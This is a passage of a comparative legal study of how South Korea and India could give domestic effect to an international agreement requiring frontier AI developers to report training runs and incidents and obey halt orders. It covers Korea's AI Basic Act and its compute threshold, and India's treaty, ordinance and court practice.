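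The Constitutional Court's ruling of November 1998 is more relevant to an agreement that would impose obligations on companies. The WTO's founding agreement had led to a heavier penalty for a customs offender, apparently because it changed import duties and Korean law punishes evasion more severely as the unpaid sum rises. The court rejected the offender's argument that the state could not increase a punishment without a statute. It reasoned that the treaty had the same effect as domestic law, so a heavier penalty under it was equivalent to one that the Assembly had enacted.

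This probably goes further than Japanese law allows, but the ruling is limited because the treaty did not create a new crime. A Korean statute had already defined the customs offence and set the sentences, and the treaty affected how severely that statute applied.

### Monist text and dualist practice

Most international lawyers in South Korea read Article 6(1) as monist. Chung has no doubt that treaties enter domestic law without a separate procedure, and the government has told United Nations committees the same. The rulings of 1998, 2005 and 2023 support this reading, since none required a statute to restate the treaty.

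Most constitutional scholars, by contrast, regard international and domestic law as separate legal orders. On their view, a treaty has force in South Korea only because the Constitution gives it force, and judges must ask what status the Constitution gives it. Yun thinks this view largely matches how the courts treat human rights treaties. She cites a survey of 3,186 decisions between 1992 and 2019 that mentioned the main human rights treaties. Courts accepted the treaty-based claim in 120 decisions and rejected it in 3,051.

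Those figures overstate the courts' hostility to treaties. Nearly all the decisions concerned conscientious objectors to military service, and courts rejected 3,000 of their claims. The survey's percentages imply that only about 120 decisions dealt with anything else, and that courts rejected the treaty claim in roughly 50 of those. The objectors won in 2018, when the Constitutional Court ruled that the lack of an alternative to military service violated the Constitution's guarantee of freedom of conscience. The court discussed the covenant but did not base its decision on it, and the Assembly then created an alternative service by statute.

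Heikal (2025), in *International Treaty Enforcement Between Constitutional Text and Institutional Practice*, calls the system functionally pluralist and rejects both labels. He argues that Korean courts tend to apply a treaty directly when it is technical and precise and does not conflict with a statute. For example, they readily enforce foreign arbitration awards under the New York Convention. But they have no settled test for direct applicability, so the outcome is harder to predict than under the two conditions the Tokyo District Court set out in the pork case.

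Heikal's description fits the record best and suggests that a Korean court would not enforce the specimen agreement against a developer without an implementing statute. The wording of duties 1 and 5 would cause much the same problems as in Japan. A court could easily treat the promise to "ensure" notice as an obligation between states, as the Supreme Court did with the anti-dumping agreement. Since duty 5 leaves the penalty to each state, a prosecutor would have no offence to charge, even under the 1998 ruling.

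The 1998 ruling could still help the Assembly design a statute. The statute could make it an offence to start a training run above the treaty's threshold without giving notice, and could set the sentence itself. If the treaty parties later lowered the threshold and the Assembly consented, the offence would cover more developers without any change to the statute. A developer might object that the Assembly had left part of a criminal rule to a treaty, but the government could answer that the amended treaty had the effect of a statute.

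### Emergency powers

If a dangerous training run were under way and the Assembly had not passed a statute, the President might turn to Article 76 of the Constitution. It allows the President to take the minimum necessary financial and economic measures, or to issue orders with the force of a statute, during internal turmoil, an external threat, a natural disaster or a grave economic crisis. The measures must be urgently needed for national security or public order, and there must be no time to wait for the Assembly to convene. A separate power covers major hostilities in which the Assembly cannot meet.

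President Kim Young-sam used the emergency economic power in August 1993 to ban bank accounts under false names without advance notice, which would have let people move their money. The President must promptly seek the Assembly's approval for such an order, and it lapses at once if the Assembly refuses.

These conditions rule out Article 76 as a routine way to carry out a treaty. They would be hard to meet even in an emergency if the Assembly was already in session. The Assembly was in session in December 2024, when 190 members reached the chamber and voted to lift President Yoon Suk Yeol's martial law within three hours of its declaration. An order to halt a training run might qualify if the Assembly was in recess and the model posed an economic threat, such as to the banking system. If the threat was less economic, such as the model helping people make biological weapons, the developer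 could argue that the order was not a financial or economic measure.

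## South Korea: using the AI Basic Act to carry out international duties

Unlike Japan, South Korea already has a statute that places safety duties on developers of very large AI models. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of the Act promotes the industry. The articles South Korea could use to carry out an international agreement are Article 4 on scope, Article 12 on the AI Safety Institute, Articles 31 to 36 on the duties of businesses, and Articles 40 and 43 on enforcement (official English version, Korea Legislation Research Institute [KLRI], 2026).

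The Act leaves many details to an enforcement decree. The President signed the decree on 21 January 2026, one day before the Act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026). The Ministry of Science and ICT, which administers the Act, adds detail through public notices and guidelines.

### Which companies the Act covers

The duties apply to "AI business operators", meaning companies that either develop AI and provide it to others or use another company's AI to offer products or services. A company that trains a model and keeps it for its own use fits neither description, so the Act has much the same gap as Japan's planned revision.

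Article 4 extends the Act to conduct abroad that affects the South Korean market or users. A developer that trains its model in Texas and offers it in Seoul is therefore covered. Under Article 36, a foreign operator without an address in South Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of four conditions in the decree. These are set out by Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*:

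- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $680 million) in the previous year
- AI revenue of at least 10 billion won (about $6.8 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least 1 million users in South Korea during the last quarter of the previous year
- an earlier fine under the Act

OpenAI and Google easily meet the first condition. The representative submits the company's safety results to the ministry, and the company is responsible for the representative's breaches. South Korean officials therefore have someone they can deliver an order to, which Japanese officials may lack.

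Article 4 also exempts AI that companies or agencies develop and use only for defence or national security. The specimen agreement has no such exemption, so South Korea would need either a second statute or an exception in the agreement. 김 (2026) reports in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* that the government is already planning a separate law for this field.

### Safety duties above 10^26 operations

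Article 32 applies to an AI system once the "cumulative amount of computation for learning" reaches a level that the decree sets. The operator must identify, assess and reduce risks "throughout the entire AI lifecycle" and set up a risk management system that "monitors and responds to AI-related safety accidents". It must submit the results of both measures to the minister.

Article 24 of the decree sets the compute threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations, the same figure as in the specimen agreement. The system must also use state-of-the-art technology, and its risks must be serious enough to have a broad and significant effect on people's lives, safety or basic rights. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* explains that a system must pass all three tests before the duties apply. A developer whose model exceeds the compute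 threshold could therefore still argue that it was not advanced or dangerous enough, an argument the specimen agreement does not allow.

Very few models met even the compute test when the duties began. Park found no South Korean model above the threshold and only a few American ones. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Park cites, estimated that training took 5 × 10^26 operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Both estimates exceed the threshold, but developers seldom publish their training compute, and officials might have excluded either model under the other two tests. The number of models above the threshold has probably risen since, as developers have released larger ones.

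IAPP's article *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* treats the training-compute threshold, which is ten times the European Union's, as one of several ways the ministry kept the Act's reach to a minimum. Park objects instead that a training threshold does not count the computing power a model uses when it answers, which developers can now increase to make the model more capable.

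The ministry can argue that the 10^26 threshold matches American practice and spares smaller companies. The government can also lower the threshold by decree, without a vote in the Assembly. The threshold is already right for the specimen agreement, and the two added tests are the bigger problem. These tests do not appear in Article 32, so a new decree could remove them.

The AI Safety Institute would do much of the technical work. It opened in November 2024 within a state-funded research institute for electronics and telecommunications, and Article 12 now gives it a statutory basis. Its staff study risks, develop evaluation methods and work with foreign institutes. They also drafted the ministry's guideline on the Article 32 duties. They could examine a developer's safety results, but only the ministry can give the developer orders.

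### High-impact AI and the problem of definitions

Articles 33 to 35 deal with "high-impact AI", meaning systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in fields such as energy, medical devices, hiring and lending. Operators must manage risks, explain results, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records. In its guideline, the ministry also expects developers to build in a kill switch.

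These duties would add little to the specimen agreement because they depend on how people use a system and begin when a company provides it. They also apply to very few products. The news agency AJP reported the government as saying that only self-driving vehicles at Level 4 or above, which need no human driver in their operating area, currently qualify. The ministry could use the decree to add further fields but has chosen not to.

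The terms "high-performance" and "high-impact" AI are easy to confuse. Officials use "high-performance" for systems above the compute threshold, and Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that one system can be both. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, argues that the Assembly should narrow the definition of an AI system. The technology trade group CCIA (2025) also asked for more precise definitions in the decree.

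Park's main criticism concerns whom the Act protects. Suppose one company develops hiring software, a second resells it, and a third uses it to reject a job applicant. The European Union's AI Act gives the third company duties towards the applicant. Under the South Korean ministry's guidelines, the third company is a "user", whom the developer and reseller must protect, and the applicant gets little protection. Park thinks a court could read the statute differently, since the guidelines do not bind judges.

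The same uncertainty would affect an international duty to report incidents. The Act does not define a safety accident, and an accident may involve several companies. At an event on 16 November 2026, the lawyer Kang Ji-won said it was unclear who had to manage which AI, ZDNet Korea reported. Kang also said that procedures for assigning blame and compensating victims were inadequate when an AI system acted on its own and caused an accident.

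The ministry has responded by publishing guidelines and running a help desk. By the end of March 2026, weekly enquiries to the desk had fallen to a third of their earlier level, according to a ZDNet Korea headline. Companies may have understood the rules better by then, or stopped worrying because fines were still far off.

### Investigations, orders and fines

Under Article 40, the ministry can investigate an operator it suspects of breaching the safety duties. It can demand documents and send officials to inspect the operator's premises. If the ministry finds a breach, Article 40(3) allows it to order the operator to stop or correct the breach.

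Article 43 sets a maximum fine of 30 million won, or about $20,500. The law firm BKL lists three grounds for a fine:

- failing to tell users in advance that a product uses high-impact or generative AI
- failing to appoint a domestic representative
- disobeying an order to stop or correct a breach

The ministry cannot directly fine a developer for neglecting the safety duties in Article 32. It must first investigate, find a breach and issue an order, and it can fine the developer only for ignoring that order. Japan's working group chose the same kind of indirect penalty. Article 42 of the Act sets criminal penalties, but for people who leak secrets they learned through official work on AI policy.

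The fine is far too small to influence a large developer. It is roughly a thirtieth of the unconfirmed maximum reported for Japan's new law and would pay for about six minutes of training on the same 100,000-chip cluster. The European Union can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The ministry has defended light sanctions as part of a policy of minimum necessary regulation. Lost customers and government contracts could cost a defiant company more than the fine, but that pressure works best on domestic companies such as Naver. A foreign developer with few South Korean customers could pay the small fine and still not comply. The Assembly could solve this with a charge that recurs until the company complies, like the one the Building Act imposes on owners who refuse to correct illegal construction.

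The ministry announced a one-year grace period for fines and investigations, lasting until at least January 2027. During this time it investigates only serious cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights abuses. No fine or corrective order under the Act appears to have become public by early December 2026. The grace period is ministry policy, not part of the statute, so the ministry could end it early if an international agreement required enforcement.

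### The complaint that the Act came too early

Businesses argued that South Korea was rushing ahead of other countries. In April 2025 Hwang Jung-a, one of the few former scientists on the Assembly's science committee, introduced a bill to delay the Act's enforcement by three years. The committee did not support it, and the National Human Rights Commission urged caution about any delay. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported that in December the ministry again refused to suspend the duties.

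The haste began in the Assembly, where the judiciary committee's chairman proposed in December 2024 that members pass the bill first and fix any unfinished parts later. Developers had one day between the final decree and the Act's start. The presidential council on AI strategy, established under the Act, later wrote that they should have had more time.

Park shares much of this criticism, but he is not neutral, because he chaired a group whose proposals became a prototype for the council's plan to amend the Act.

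The complaint is fair for small companies that had to work out whether their products were high-impact, but much weaker for frontier developers. They have large legal departments, and they had four months' warning because the draft decree of September 2025 already contained the 10^26 threshold. The grace period has also given every company time to adapt.

### What each level of rule can change

The Constitution limits the government's use of notices and decrees to carry out an international agreement, even though they would bind developers sooner. Article 75 allows a presidential decree only on matters that a statute has specifically delegated, or to carry out a statute. Article 95 places similar limits on ministerial rules.

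| Level of rule | What it can change | How long recent changes took |
|---|---|---|
| Ministerial notice | How operators carry out the Article 32 duties and submit their results | About four months from the published drafts to the start of the Act |
| Enforcement decree | The compute threshold and the two added tests; the conditions for appointing a representative; new high-impact fields | About ten weeks from public notice to signature for the first decree; about two months for the 2026 revision |
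| Act of the National Assembly | New duties; who counts as an operator; a power to halt training; the maximum fine | Three and a half years from an early bill to the Act; later amendments were faster but mainly promoted the industry |

The ministry took public comments on the first decree for 40 days, from 12 November to 22 December 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*. The President signed it a month later, about four months after an informal draft became public in September. The ministry published a draft of the revised decree in May 2026, and the government approved it on 14 July, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026). It took effect a week later. Ministerial notices normally need only 20 days of public comment, so a simple change made by notice could be faster still.

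The passage of statutes is harder to predict. The National Assembly considered eleven AI bills between 2021 and 2024, and all lapsed. Rights groups and the human rights commission had objected to a clause that would have allowed new AI products first and regulated them later. The next Assembly received nineteen bills, merged them on 26 November 2024 and passed the merged bill a month later, by 260 votes to 1 with 3 abstentions.

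Amendments have since come quickly. The government promulgated one on 20 January 2026, and the part that reorganised the national AI committee took effect two days later. Other parts, including those on public-sector use of AI, followed on 21 July. In October, Newspim reported another amendment, which requires publicly funded projects to share their AI training data through a central hub. These changes place very little burden on developers, so they do not show how quickly the Assembly would approve a power to stop training runs.

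The ministry can save time by asking a member of the Assembly to introduce its bill, because a member's bill does not need the advance public notice and regulatory impact assessment that a government bill does. Only about 6 percent of South Korean statutes begin as government bills.

### Duties 1, 2 and 5 under the Act

Suppose Naver planned to train a new model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Article 32 would not require advance notice, because the model would not yet have used any computation. The duties would apply only once training passed 10^26 operations and the model met the other two tests. If Naver planned further training for a model already above the threshold, the ministry could try to require notice through its risk management rules, since Article 32 covers the whole life of a system.

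The Assembly would have to amend the Act to cover new models. It could add a duty to notify the government of planned training runs and extend the definition of an operator to companies that train models without providing them. A decree could then set the threshold, and a ministerial notice could specify the form and deadline for notifications. If the treaty parties later lowered the threshold, the government could match it within a few months by issuing a new decree.

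The Act comes closer to meeting duty 2. A covered operator must already monitor and respond to safety accidents and submit the results of its measures, but Article 32 sets no deadline for reporting an accident. The ministry could issue a notice that treats each serious accident as a result the operator must submit within 72 hours. Issuing the notice might take only a month or two. A developer could object that "results" means a periodic account of its safety measures, and that the ministry had created a new duty without the Assembly's approval.

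An amendment would be safer and could follow the model of South Korean privacy law. The Personal Information Protection Act requires companies to report serious data leaks, and its enforcement decree sets a 72-hour deadline. The Assembly could likewise put the duty to report AI incidents in the statute and leave the deadline and the definition of a serious incident to the decree. The amendment could also cover companies below the compute threshold, since duty 2 has no threshold.

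Duty 5 needs the largest change. If Naver ignored its duty to reduce risks, the ministry could order it to stop or correct the breach. But training a dangerous model is not in itself a breach of the Act. A developer that had assessed the risks, written a plan and submitted its results could continue the training run even if officials found the plan unconvincing. Officials might argue that the developer had not actually reduced the risks, but they would have to investigate before issuing an order, and the run might be over by then.

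The Assembly would therefore have to raise the fine and create a power to halt training without an earlier breach. Neither a decree nor a notice could make these changes. A bill with the ruling party's support could perhaps pass in a few months, as the 2026 investment act did, but the AI Basic Act's history suggests that a disputed bill could take years.

### The revision under way in 2026

Frontier AI incidents in 2026 have revived interest in the Act. In September, *AGI 향해 질주하는 AI* (정, 2026) linked the growing calls to slow AI development to a series of safety accidents and rapid gains in capability. It presented "safe acceleration" as South Korea's answer, which suggests little support for halting training runs.

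Members of the Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. Some would strengthen controls. Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party proposed that the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. His bill is the closest of the nine to duty 5, but 안 mentions no power to stop training. Kim Hyun of the ruling Democratic Party proposed that companies set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do and manage the risks of connecting them to outside systems. Several of the other bills would ease the rules on labelling AI-generated content or widen protection for workers and children.

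The ministry is preparing its own revision. In March it set up a study group of about 50 people, with separate panels for academics, industry and civil society. In September a smaller group began turning the panels' ideas into draft articles. This group is also examining AI agents and the main bills in the Assembly. Where the panels disagree sharply, the drafters may write two versions of an article. The ministry planned to move ahead with the reform in the last quarter of 2026.

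On 6 November the national AI committee adopted a rule that ministries should amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before proposing new ones (박, 2026, *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*). The government would therefore probably carry out an AI agreement by amending the Act. If diplomats agreed on a text soon, the ministry could add the new duties to the revision it is already drafting. However, the council's published list of changes for that revision covers who has which duties and whom the Act protects, but not notice before training or a power to stop it.

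## India: concluding treaties by executive decision and giving them effect through Parliament

India's government can ratify a treaty without a vote in Parliament, even if the treaty calls for new duties on companies, whereas in Japan and South Korea such a treaty would need parliament's approval. But India is dualist, so those duties would bind AI developers in India only once Parliament had passed a statute or the President had issued an ordinance, a temporary law made on the government's advice while Parliament is not in session.

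### The constitutional powers

The Constitution has no separate article on who concludes treaties, but Article 73 extends the national government's executive power to every subject on which Parliament can make laws. Those subjects include foreign affairs (Entry 10 of the Union List, which sets out Parliament's exclusive subjects) and the making and implementing of treaties (Entry 14). Parliament could therefore pass an act on how the government concludes treaties, but it has not done so, and the government follows its own procedure.

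Article 253 of the Constitution of India allows Parliament to make any law for the whole country to implement a treaty, even on subjects that normally belong to the states, such as agriculture and police. By contrast, the Privy Council, then the highest court of appeal for much of the British Empire, held in 1937 that Canada's federal parliament could not implement labour treaties because labour law belonged to the provinces. The National Commission to Review the Working of the Constitution, in *Treaty-Making Power Under Our Constitution* (2001), presumed that India's drafters knew of this ruling and chose to depart from it.

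An AI statute might not need Article 253, because the Constitution's lists of legislative subjects do not include AI and Article 248 lets Parliament legislate on all unlisted subjects. But Article 253 would help if the statute touched on state subjects such as land or policing. Article 253 also covers decisions of international conferences, which need not be treaties. Parliament relied on decisions of the 1972 United Nations conference in Stockholm when it passed the Environment (Protection) Act in 1986. It could perhaps do the same with the declaration from the New Delhi AI summit of February 2026, a voluntary text that 91 countries have endorsed, according to PRS Legislative Research (2026).

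Article 51(c) directs the state to foster respect for international law and treaty obligations. It is one of the Constitution's directive principles, which guide government but which courts cannot enforce. Judges mostly use it as a reason to interpret Indian law in line with treaties.

In 1994 a group of petitioners asked the Bombay High Court to stop the government from joining the WTO agreements without the consent of Parliament and the state legislatures. They argued that the agreements dealt with agriculture and irrigation, which are state subjects, and that Article 73 does not normally give the government power over state subjects. In *P.B. Samant And Others vs Union Of India And Another* (1994), the court rejected the petition. It reasoned that if Parliament could legislate on state subjects to implement a treaty, the government could conclude a treaty on them, and that whether to join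 was a policy decision for the government. A developer who challenged India's ratification of an AI agreement would probably lose for the same reasons.

### From a ministry's proposal to ratification

The ministry responsible for a treaty's subject consults other ministries and asks the law ministry which statutes would have to change. The Cabinet then approves the treaty, and a representative signs it. For ratification, the responsible ministry sends the signed text and the Cabinet's approval to the Legal and Treaties Division of the Ministry of External Affairs. The division prepares an instrument of ratification, the President signs and seals it, and India deposits it with the treaty's depositary.

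The main cause of delay is the government's own rule that India should ratify a treaty only after Parliament has amended the relevant laws or passed new ones. *Process for Ratification of Treaties in India* (Shanthakumar, 2018) says that the proposal to join a treaty should state that India will follow this order. India's practice is therefore much the same as Japan's. The rule is administrative, so the Cabinet could presumably waive it for an urgent agreement.

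The government relaxed another part of the procedure on 18 February 2026. *Cabinet Approval Relaxed for Certain International Instruments*, a note by the law firm Fox Mandal, explains that some documents signed during visits by the prime minister or a foreign leader no longer need prior Cabinet approval. The Legal and Treaties Division must check these documents, which must not create binding financial commitments or have "treaty", "convention" or "agreement" in their titles. The Cabinet receives a list of them every six months. The Wire's *No Prior Cabinet Approval Needed for Some Pacts Signed During PM's Visits* criticised the change for leaving ministers almost no chance to examine such documents.

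This exemption would make it easier for India to sign a non-binding AI statement during a state visit. But its conditions concern a document's cost and title, so a legally binding "protocol" that cost nothing might also qualify. The specimen agreement almost certainly would not, because documents that must go to the Cabinet Committee on Security are excluded, and an agreement on dangerous AI models and export licences has obvious security implications.

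### The campaign for a vote in Parliament

Many members of Parliament objected to the way India joined the WTO. In November 1993 a 40-member parliamentary committee examined the draft agreement on intellectual property. The committee opposed the main terms, including patents on medicines themselves, which it expected to raise prices. The government signed the agreement in 1994 in nearly the same form without consulting the committee again.

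Several members had already proposed amending the Constitution. In February 1992 M.A. Baby, a member of the upper house, gave notice of a bill under which treaties, memoranda and foreign loans would take effect only after both houses approved them. In 1993 George Fernandes proposed that ratification require the support of at least half of all members of each house and a majority in the legislatures of at least half the states. Neither bill became law.

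In a debate recorded in the Rajya Sabha's *The Constitution (Amendment) Bill, 1992* (1996), Baby argued that requiring a vote in Parliament would strengthen India's negotiators, because they could tell other countries that Parliament would reject a bad text. He also warned that a government might sign a treaty and then fail to get the implementing laws through Parliament. By then he was willing to accept an ordinary statute instead of a constitutional amendment and to exempt some agreements. *Parliamentary Involvement in Respect of International Tax Treaties in India* likewise suggests that a bigger role for Parliament could improve India's bargaining position.

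In May 1994 the government told the upper house that it had no plans for such an amendment. In the Bombay case, its lawyer argued that the WTO agreements would take effect only through legislation and that both houses had already discussed them.

Pranab Mukherjee, who had been commerce minister when India signed the WTO agreements, gave a fuller defence in March 1997, speaking as an ordinary member. He pointed out that the US Senate had rejected the Treaty of Versailles, which President Wilson had helped negotiate. He doubted that Parliament would have approved India's recent treaty with Bangladesh on sharing Ganges water. Parliament already passed huge budgets without discussion, he said, so it could hardly study every treaty, but it could always refuse to pass the laws a treaty required.

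Mukherjee's last point is fairly persuasive for an AI agreement, since Parliament would decide whether the agreement's duties applied to developers. But if India had already ratified the agreement, Parliament's refusal to legislate would put the country in breach. Parliament also has no such control over treaties that need no new law.

The review commission's 2001 paper addressed the problem of time by proposing a committee of 10 to 15 members from all parties. The committee would receive each treaty with a statement of its likely effects and decide within four weeks whether the full Parliament should consider it. Parliament would approve the more important treaties before ratification and would be involved in major trade agreements during negotiations. Parliament has not passed a law to adopt these proposals. If it did, India's procedure would be closer to South Korea's, and a major AI agreement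 would need Parliament's approval before ratification as well as any legislation required to give it effect.

### When a treaty needs a law

Two border disputes with Pakistan produced the main rules. In 1958 the two prime ministers agreed to divide Berubari, an area of West Bengal, and to exchange enclaves, pieces of each country that lay entirely inside the other. The President asked the Supreme Court whether this required legislation. In March 1960, in *In Re: The Berubari Union and Exchange of Enclaves*, the court advised that India could give up territory only by constitutional amendment, because the Constitution defines the country's territory. Parliament passed an amendment that December, but India exchanged the enclaves only in 2015, with Bangladesh, after a further amendment.

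The second dispute concerned the Rann of Kutch, a salt marsh. After fighting in 1965, India and Pakistan sent the question to a tribunal, which awarded Pakistan three sectors and two inlets in 1968. Several people asked the Supreme Court to stop the government from carrying out the award without a constitutional amendment. The court refused in *Maganbhai Ishwarbhai Patel v. Union of India* (1969). It held that the boundary had always been uncertain, so settling it gave away no Indian territory, and the government could carry out the award by exchanging letters with Pakistan.

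In a separate opinion agreeing with the result, Justice J.C. Shah stated the rule that later courts have followed. The government may enter into a treaty without legislation, but it needs legislation to carry the treaty out if the treaty "operates to restrict the rights of citizens or others or modifies the laws". The words "or others" matter for AI because they also protect foreign companies.

Chief Justice Hidayatullah, writing for the other four judges, added two principles from English law and held that both apply in India. A government cannot acquire new rights against its citizens by making a treaty with a foreign power, and a treaty cannot by itself create a new offence.

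The government can still do much without a statute if it does not infringe legal rights. In 1955 the Supreme Court allowed Punjab to take over school textbook publishing by executive decision. Private publishers lost business, but they had no legal right to have the state choose their books.

### What courts do with a treaty that has no statute

Courts often use such treaties to interpret Indian law. In *Jolly George Varghese v. Bank of Cochin* (1980), two men who owed money to a bank faced arrest under India's code of civil procedure. India had accepted the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids imprisonment merely for failing to pay a contractual debt. The Supreme Court held that it was bound by the code, not the covenant. But it interpreted the code to allow arrest only if the debtor had acted in bad faith, such as by refusing to pay when he had the money.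 It based this interpretation on both the covenant and the constitutional right to personal liberty.

This method is limited because an act of Parliament prevails over international law when the two conflict. The Supreme Court said so in the Gramophone Company case of 1984, while also saying that Indian courts should apply international law where they could. A record company wanted to stop pirated cassettes passing through Calcutta from Singapore to Nepal. India's copyright law banned the import of pirated copies, but the importer argued that goods in transit to Nepal were not imports. The Court held that "import" included goods in transit and that India's treaties with Nepal did not protect pirated cassettes.

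The Supreme Court went furthest in Vishaka, a 1997 case about sexual harassment at work. Women's groups brought the case after a social worker was gang-raped in Rajasthan. India had ratified the United Nations convention on discrimination against women but had no statute on workplace harassment. The court used the convention to interpret the constitutional rights to equality, life and freedom to work. It then issued guidelines that required public and private employers to prevent harassment and set up complaints committees. The guidelines remained binding until Parliament passed a statute 16 years later.

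Vishaka is the best precedent for having a court enforce an AI agreement without a statute, because the court's guidelines gave private companies new duties. But the guidelines created no new offence or fine. The court also based them on fundamental rights and used the convention only to help define what those rights required. In another 1997 case, about two men killed by police in Manipur, the Supreme Court used the civil rights covenant in the same way. The judges noted the objection that the government alone ratifies treaties, while only Parliament makes law, and left the wider question for later.

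A court might accept that the right to life requires some protection against dangerous AI, but it would have to go much further to derive a threshold of 10^26 operations from that right.

### Tax treaties and notifications

Parliament can authorise the government in advance to put a category of treaties into effect. Section 90 of the Income Tax Act 1961 let the government apply tax treaties by publishing a notification in the official gazette. In 2003, in a case brought by the campaign group Azadi Bachao Andolan, the Supreme Court confirmed that a tax treaty notified in this way prevails over the ordinary tax law. The Income Tax Act 2025, which replaced the 1961 act on 1 April 2026, gives the government the same power in section 159.

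The Supreme Court strictly applied the notification requirement in *Assessing Officer v. Nestle SA* (2023). India's tax treaties with the Netherlands, France and Switzerland promised these countries better terms if India later gave such terms to another member of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). India's treaties with Lithuania, Colombia and Slovenia set lower tax rates, but those countries joined the OECD only after agreeing to them. Nestle and other companies claimed the lower rates, and the Delhi High Court ruled in their favour before the dispute reached the Supreme Court.

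The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 19 October 2023. It held that the other country must already have been an OECD member when it made its treaty with India, and that no company could claim better terms until the government issued a notification. SCC Online's *Notification under Section 90(1) of Income Tax Act mandatory for giving effect* describes the evidence of India's earlier practice. For example, Germany obtained better terms in October 1996, but India extended them to the Netherlands only by a notification in August 1999.

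The companies lost their claim to a treaty benefit because India had not taken the necessary domestic step. A government trying to impose a burden under an unimplemented treaty would have a much weaker case. The ruling also led Switzerland to announce in December 2024 that it would stop applying the clause to Indian companies from the start of 2025.

Courts may still consult a treaty if the law implementing it is ambiguous, according to Deloitte's summary of the ruling, *Apex court interprets MFN clause in certain tax treaties*. Bloomberg Government's *India Court Decisions on MLI Require Separate Notifications* reports that later decisions extended the notification requirement to an international convention that changes many tax treaties at once.

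Parliament could put a clause like the one for tax treaties into an AI statute. If the treaty parties lowered the threshold for reporting training runs to governments, ministers could apply the change to developers by notification. But the tax clause mostly reduces what taxpayers owe, whereas an AI clause would extend developers' duties. Indian courts do not let Parliament delegate essential policy choices, so the statute would have to set the basic duty and the penalty, and give some guidance on when ministers could change the threshold.

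### Making law by ordinance

Article 123 lets the government legislate without waiting for Parliament. The President may issue an ordinance if immediate action is necessary, unless both houses are in session. In practice the Cabinet decides, because the President acts on its advice. An ordinance has the same force and constitutional limits as an act of Parliament, and it can create offences.

The process can take a single day. On 18 September 2019 the Cabinet approved a ban on electronic cigarettes, and the President issued it as an ordinance the same day. Anyone who made or sold the devices faced up to a year in prison for a first offence. Parliament replaced the ordinance with an act that December.

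The government must lay an ordinance before both houses when they reassemble. The ordinance expires six weeks later unless Parliament has replaced it with an act, or sooner if both houses vote against it. An AI ordinance issued on 10 April 2027, with Parliament returning on 20 July, would expire at the end of August. To replace it, the government would need a simple majority in each house. If the houses disagreed, the government could call a joint sitting, in which the much larger lower house usually prevails. Prime Minister Narendra Modi's party has relied on allies for its lower-house majority since 2024, so it would need their support.

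When the government can issue an ordinance depends on the parliamentary calendar. A break within a session, such as the one between 13 February and 9 March 2026, does not normally count as time out of session. To issue an ordinance during such a break, the government would first have to end the session of at least one house, as it did in March 2015 to renew an ordinance on land acquisition.

The Supreme Court has restricted repeated use of this power in two cases about state governors, who can issue ordinances under similar rules. The economist D.C. Wadhwa found that Bihar had issued 256 ordinances between 1967 and 1981 and kept some in force for up to 14 years by reissuing them. In 1986 the court called this a fraud on the Constitution, though it allowed exceptions, such as when a legislature had too little time to consider a bill.

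In January 2017 the court took a stricter view of a series of ordinances through which Bihar had taken control of 429 Sanskrit schools. The state had never laid them before its legislature. The court held that laying an ordinance is mandatory and that judges may examine whether there was any relevant basis for issuing it. It also held that rights and liabilities created under an ordinance do not automatically survive its expiry. A developer fined under an AI ordinance that later expired could use this last point to contest the fine.

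India has used ordinances to carry out a disputed treaty. Under the WTO agreement on intellectual property, it had to start accepting patent applications for medicines on 1 January 1995. The President issued an ordinance on 31 December 1994, but it expired the following March because the replacement bill had passed the lower house and stalled in the upper house. The government told patent officials to keep accepting applications anyway, although the existing statute required them to refuse such patents. The United States brought a complaint, and in December 1997 the WTO's Appellate Body found that these instructions did not give applicants a sound legal basis. The President issued a second ordinance in January 1999, and Parliament passed an act to replace it that March.

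The same could happen with an AI agreement. Within a week, the government could issue an ordinance to meet its own rule that legislation should come first, and then ratify the agreement. If the upper house then blocked the bill to replace the ordinance, developers' duties would lapse within months, but India would still be bound by the agreement.

### Duties 1 and 5

Suppose India ratified the specimen agreement without a statute or an ordinance, and a developer in Hyderabad then started a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations without telling the government.

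The developer would have broken no Indian law by ignoring duty 1. A compulsory notice restricts how a company does business, so the Maganbhai rule requires legislation to impose it. Officials could look for a suitable power in an existing statute, such as the Information Technology Act, and ask a court to resolve any ambiguity in line with the treaty, but the court could not add a duty missing from the statute.

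The government has one way to obtain advance notice of large runs without legislation, which is to make it a condition of renting the IndiaAI Mission's subsidised processors. Nobody has a legal right to subsidised computing power, just as the Punjab publishers had no right to the state's textbook orders. The condition would not reach a developer that used its own chips or rented them at full price.

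Duty 5 depends even more on legislation. An order to halt the run would restrict the developer's business and perhaps its use of its own property, and a treaty cannot give the government that power. Without legislation, a court also could not punish the developer for refusing, because Article 20(1) of the Constitution allows people to be convicted only for breaking a law that was in force when they acted.

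If Parliament was out of session, an ordinance could within days require notice of every run above 10^26 operations, let a named official order a run to stop, and set prison terms and fines. The Hyderabad developer could not be punished for starting without notice before the ordinance took effect, but it would commit an offence if it continued after being ordered to stop.

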